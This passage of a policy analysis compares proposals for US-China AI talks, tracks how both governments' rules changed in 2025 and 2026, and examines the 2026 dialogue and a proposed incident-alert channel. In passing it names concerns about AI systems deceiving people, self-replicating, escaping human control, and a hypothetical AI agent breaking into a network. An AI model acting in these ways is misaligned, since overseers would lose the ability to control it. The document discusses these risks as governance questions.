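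This analysis supports the proposals on C2PA-style provenance, which counts as verification, and on technical standards, which count as protocols. It gives less support to talks on adversarial testing or dangerous capabilities, which fall under evaluations. Siddiqui co-wrote both papers, which are compatible because Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid evaluations, and some conversations about testing reveal much less than joint research. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest agreeing on what counts as an "AI incident" so that countries can compare their reports. They did not assess how beneficial cooperation in each area would be.

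### Experts' statements and a list from Tsinghua

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by policymakers and prominent experts instead of comparing policies. They began their Chinese search with the usual term for artificial general intelligence and added related terms as they found them. Experts in both countries worried about loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default.

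Statements can reveal a concern before it reaches policy, and those collected by Wasil and Durgin make loss of control look like a promising topic. However, Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so they could not show how common such views were. They also call their method subjective. The later draft standard omitted one of their Chinese examples, the TC260 warning about deception and self-replication.

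Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University wrote about what a Chinese participant might want to discuss. Their article came out in January 2024, before the Geneva talks, and CSIS, an American think tank, published it in English as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They expected more agreement on non-military topics than on military ones, and proposed a common text on basic principles, exchanges about domestic regulation, shared methods for identifying AI-generated video and text, and joint action against crime and terrorism.

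They did not propose tests for dangerous capabilities, and thought that fears of superintelligence wiping out humanity had a touch of "science fiction and romanticism". Their topics included avoiding the "misuse of export control tools". Siddiqui and colleagues excluded export controls under their sensitivity test, though the subject may be the most important one for the Chinese side.

Wang and Zhu were also pessimistic about military AI. They noted that the United States had dropped a clause on human control of nuclear launches from a declaration in 2023 because related arms control was too difficult. Ten months after their article, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control nuclear launches. Chinese opinion about loss of control over AI has also changed. In 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported on Chinese authors who warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological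 and financial crises, and who thought only China and the United States could lead a response.

The methods agree most about non-state actors and least about testing for dangerous capabilities.

| Topic | ChinaTalk poll | IAPS brief | Bucknall paper | Tsinghua list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | In the leading group | Evasive capabilities only | Harder area | Absent |
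| Keeping AI from non-state actors | In the leading group | Lower risk | Not assessed | Included, as crime and terrorism |
| Technical standards | Not in the leading group | Lower risk, as best practices | Easier area | Limited to identifying AI content |
| Content provenance | Not in the leading group | Absent | Easier area | Included |

Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the sources are connected. Siddiqui commented on Guest and Williams's brief and co-wrote the Bucknall paper, and Kimmel borrowed topics from the 2025 study. The Tsinghua list is the most independent of the four, so its inclusion of provenance and terrorism is probably the best outside support for those proposals.

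### The case against holding talks

Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China treats safety talks as a way to obtain American technology. McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council. In his account of the Geneva talks, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same mismatch. According to the White House's list, however, not all the Chinese delegates were diplomats.

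McGuire accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. He doubts that Beijing would keep an agreement or that anyone could verify it, and he points to China's long refusal to negotiate substantive arms control. He would limit talks to safety while tightening export controls. He thinks this could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four months, after which China would have reason to bargain seriously.

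The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that last step. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. If Chinese leaders think about AI in the same way, falling further behind would make them less willing to accept limits, at least until they had caught up.

According to Kimmel, other critics argue that long negotiations help whichever side prefers the status quo, and that both governments may want to look responsible while doing nothing. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) doubts that guardrails nobody can enforce or verify would constrain China.

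MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reply that the two sides can talk without negotiating. Technical experts would share ways to assess and reduce a few risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would owe the other anything in return, so there would be no promise to break. Their approach would also postpone red lines until the two sides trust each other more, whereas Siddiqui and colleagues would put them on the official agenda.

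Sheehan's version of this reply is "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does. This fairly answers the worry about delay, provided neither government puts off its own safety measures while it talks. Sheehan says the Americans should leave the talks if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for chips.

On leaks, Sheehan argues that a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. The principle is sound, but nobody can measure the two effects that precisely in advance, and for tests of offensive capabilities, the gain in capability could easily outweigh the gain in safety. Sheehan suggests falling back on broader approaches to testing if technical exchanges look too risky.

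Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials see another benefit in talks, which could show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. But Chinese delegates could learn the same about the United States, and Guest and Williams wanted to avoid such unintended disclosure.

Export controls remain the hardest problem. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a split between experts who think safety talks require firm or tighter controls and those who think the talks require looser ones. McGuire, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chips out of the talks. That would prevent the talks from becoming a trade negotiation, but it would give Beijing less reason to attend.

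## What happened to the documents and the talks, 2025 to 2026

After Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, Siddiqui and colleagues argued in the conference version of their study that American policy had been fairly continuous from one president to the next. They expected the United States to keep engaging in global standards-setting, controlling exports of advanced chips, and showing a "limited but important willingness" to negotiate with Beijing. They thought the most notable change so far was in framing, because Trump's officials avoided the word "safety".

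These expectations have held up fairly well. Trump's officials still compete with China in standards bodies and restrict chips, and they resumed official talks on AI after a long pause. But all three are about how the United States deals with other countries, while the overlap ratings depend on what American documents said about subjects such as bias, testing and registration. A president could therefore keep the chip controls and drop most of what the ratings were based on.

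### What replaced the Biden order

Three days after the rescission, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever hindered American dominance in AI. The rescission had already ended the duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

Siddiqui and colleagues had cited the survival of the US AI Safety Institute as a sign of continuity. In June 2025, the month of the FAccT conference, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute survived with a narrower job that still included the capabilities the study had proposed for official talks.

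*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models for national security risks together with their developers. The plan also supported research on interpretability and robustness, and called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. It did not single out for removal the framework's definitions of transparency, reliability and robustness, which the study had used as its American definitions.

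By the summer of 2026, the administration was willing in at least one case to go further than Biden, whose order had not given the government a way to withdraw a model. It pressed the American developer Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

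### New Chinese rules

China meanwhile turned several of its policies into firmer rules. Four government bodies led by the internet regulator issued measures on labelling AI-made content, which took effect in September 2025. Providers must add labels that people can see or hear, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must also check for the hidden labels.

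TC260's safety requirements for generative AI became a national standard, which took effect in November 2025 and still focused mainly on content risks. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025, gave more attention to frontier risks. It warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and that people could lose control of AI systems. But the framework is guidance, and a company can still meet the national standard without measuring uplift (how much a model increases someone's ability to cause harm).

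### Ratings that would probably change

Nobody has coded the newer documents with the study's method, so any new grades can only be inferences from the texts. Four grades seem most likely to change.

The rating for licensing or registration would probably fall from moderate to weak. China still requires companies to file their public AI services with regulators, but the American reporting rule that made the two systems look comparable no longer exists.

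Bias would probably fall too. Biden's officials worried about discrimination in hiring and housing, but in July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral". The American and Chinese governments now both have views on the political content of a model's answers, but they want very different answers, so this gives them little basis for dialogue.

The overlap on dangerous capabilities would be rated higher, perhaps on the border between moderate and strong. The American centre tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and China's main framework on AI safety now covers weapons and loss of control. The best reason not to call the overlap strong is the remaining difference between measuring what a model can do and checking what it writes.

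Content labelling is the hardest topic to judge. China has expanded a limited labelling duty into a detailed system, while the American order that required agencies to write guidance is no longer in force. The official positions are further apart than in 2024. However, American companies still label some of their models' output, so the rating might stay at moderate if company documents are included.

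### The road to Washington, May to September 2026

Only China formally announced the restart of official talks. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, farm exports and new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had confirmed the dialogue only informally, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted.

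Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter. They began about eighteen weeks after the summit.

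Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency and the first since the Geneva talks 28 months earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

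The Chinese side described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" as part of economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This setting helps because Bessent and He already met regularly and had the authority to make deals. But it also ties the AI talks to the state of the trade relationship, and neither man specializes in testing models.

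Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Within a day, the two governments had issued separate lists of outcomes that included a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

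The two lists are almost identical on AI, except for the dialogue's name and the timing of its next exchange. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" whose next exchange "will occur by November 2026". China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026".

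"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers usually use it to mean machines far more capable than people, so a reader of only the American text might think the dialogue was about hypothetical future systems. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term does not appear in the Chinese list. The difference is harmless as long as both sides know what they mean, but it could matter if they ever had to settle which systems an agreement covers.

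### The exchange due in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it.

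Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

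If Bessent's account is right, the two countries have gone well beyond the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later in the same interview of "major military actions". The second wording would allow a drone to choose a small target by itself. The Chinese account includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention the armed forces. Until the governments publish an agreed text, it is safer to treat what Bessent reported as an American description of a conversation.

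Neither account mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue, and it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Officials could perhaps count the leaders' discussion as that exchange, which would satisfy the wording of both lists, but it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of people who know how to test models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement in Shenzhen on minimum guardrails, but neither Bessent nor the Chinese account mentions one. On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

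### The real agenda and the four recommendations

| Topics recommended in 2025 | What happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Official talks on dangerous capabilities, red lines and non-state actors | Bessent named non-state actors in May and testing before release in November; the governments announced no red lines on capabilities |
| Standards talks on commercial products | Absent from the Chinese list of outcomes and Bessent's November agenda |
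| Provenance, through industry groups | Also absent from both; a Chinese scholar proposed exchanges |
| Track II on computing thresholds, registration and AI for safety | Unofficial dialogues continued, but on broader subjects |
| Not recommended: an incident channel | Agreed in September |

The official agenda fits the first recommendation well, but this does not show that the study influenced either government. Officials could have found these topics in many other sources, including the Bletchley Declaration and Wang and Zhu's list from Tsinghua. The study may have helped keep the topics under discussion, but they would probably have come up without it.

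The study's method was unlikely to lead to the idea of an incident channel, the most concrete result so far. Governments set up a direct line by agreement with each other, so neither country's domestic rules would normally mention one. The study also left out international declarations, which made such arrangements even harder to find. The idea did circulate among people who started from what might go wrong between the two countries. For example, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents just before the May summit.

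Unofficial talks have continued alongside the official ones. According to a text from an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy, published by NCUSCR (2026), the committee that later hosted Bessent's speech, both delegations saw systemic AI risks that no country could handle alone. The Chinese centre CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have worked together on AI and security since 2019. In June 2026, CISS issued *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) to accompany the restart of official talks. These contacts show that Track II is active, but they give little indication of whether it has advanced the topics that Siddiqui and colleagues proposed for it.

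### Copying, chips and open models

American companies accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda for the September summit, though the Chinese list of outcomes does not include it. The accusation makes technical exchanges harder to defend in Washington, because officials would have to explain why they were discussing American models with a country they suspect of copying them.

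Each side also distrusts the other's reasons for talking. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage in AI. Bessent said after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

The talks excluded export controls, but the controls still affected the relationship. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies rent. Disputes over chips remained after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new restrictions would test the détente.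 He Lifeng handles both trade and AI, so he can hardly ignore one while discussing the other.

MacCarthy and Schonander add open-source models and China's access to American models to the list of unsettled questions. Open-source models could be an awkward subject in the talks on non-state actors, because several leading Chinese companies publish their model weights, and no government can take back a model once a terrorist group has downloaded it. A serious American proposal might therefore ask China to restrict the publication of weights, which has helped its companies win users around the world.

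### When to send an alert

The incident channel has been named, but few details of how it would work are public. Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But neither government has said who would staff the line, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

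In the Fable and Mythos case, the models were American, so under Bessent's description the United States would send the warning. But the hacking was linked to China, and American officials might not want to tell Beijing what they had noticed. The channel also connects governments, while companies run most of the models, and a government cannot warn anyone about an incident that a company has not disclosed.

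Even a prompt alert helps only if the other side believes it. Xiao warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose that a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American network and Beijing sends a message calling it an accident. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the message is true is

P(accident | alert) = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the Americans' estimate, before the message, of the chance of an accident, t is the chance that Beijing would send the message after a real accident, and f is the chance that Beijing would send it to cover up an attack. Suppose a is 20% and t is 90%. If f is 30%, the message raises the chance of an accident to only 43%, and the Americans should still think an attack more likely. If f is 5%, the chance rises to 82%. A telephone line alone does little to lower f. Sending technical records with each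 alert would do more, because it is harder to support a false story with records the other side can check.

The newsletter issue on the May agreement reports several proposals by Chinese scholars that are relevant to this problem. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants exchanges on incident reports, model evaluation, adversarial testing and content provenance, but says that China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, would turn the statement on nuclear weapons into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk, and then bring in other nuclear powers. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

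American analysts have suggested similarly modest steps. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy want the two governments to start talking regularly before the first AI crisis. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first talks to try only to define basic terms, such as "frontier AI model". Even that would help, because officials cannot set a threshold for alerts until they agree on which models it covers.

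Xiao's own suggestion is to hold joint or parallel exercises in which officials work through imagined AI incidents. These exercises would require less trust than sharing test results, because neither side would have to reveal anything about a real model. Officials would also learn which events the other side expects to be told about, and how quickly.
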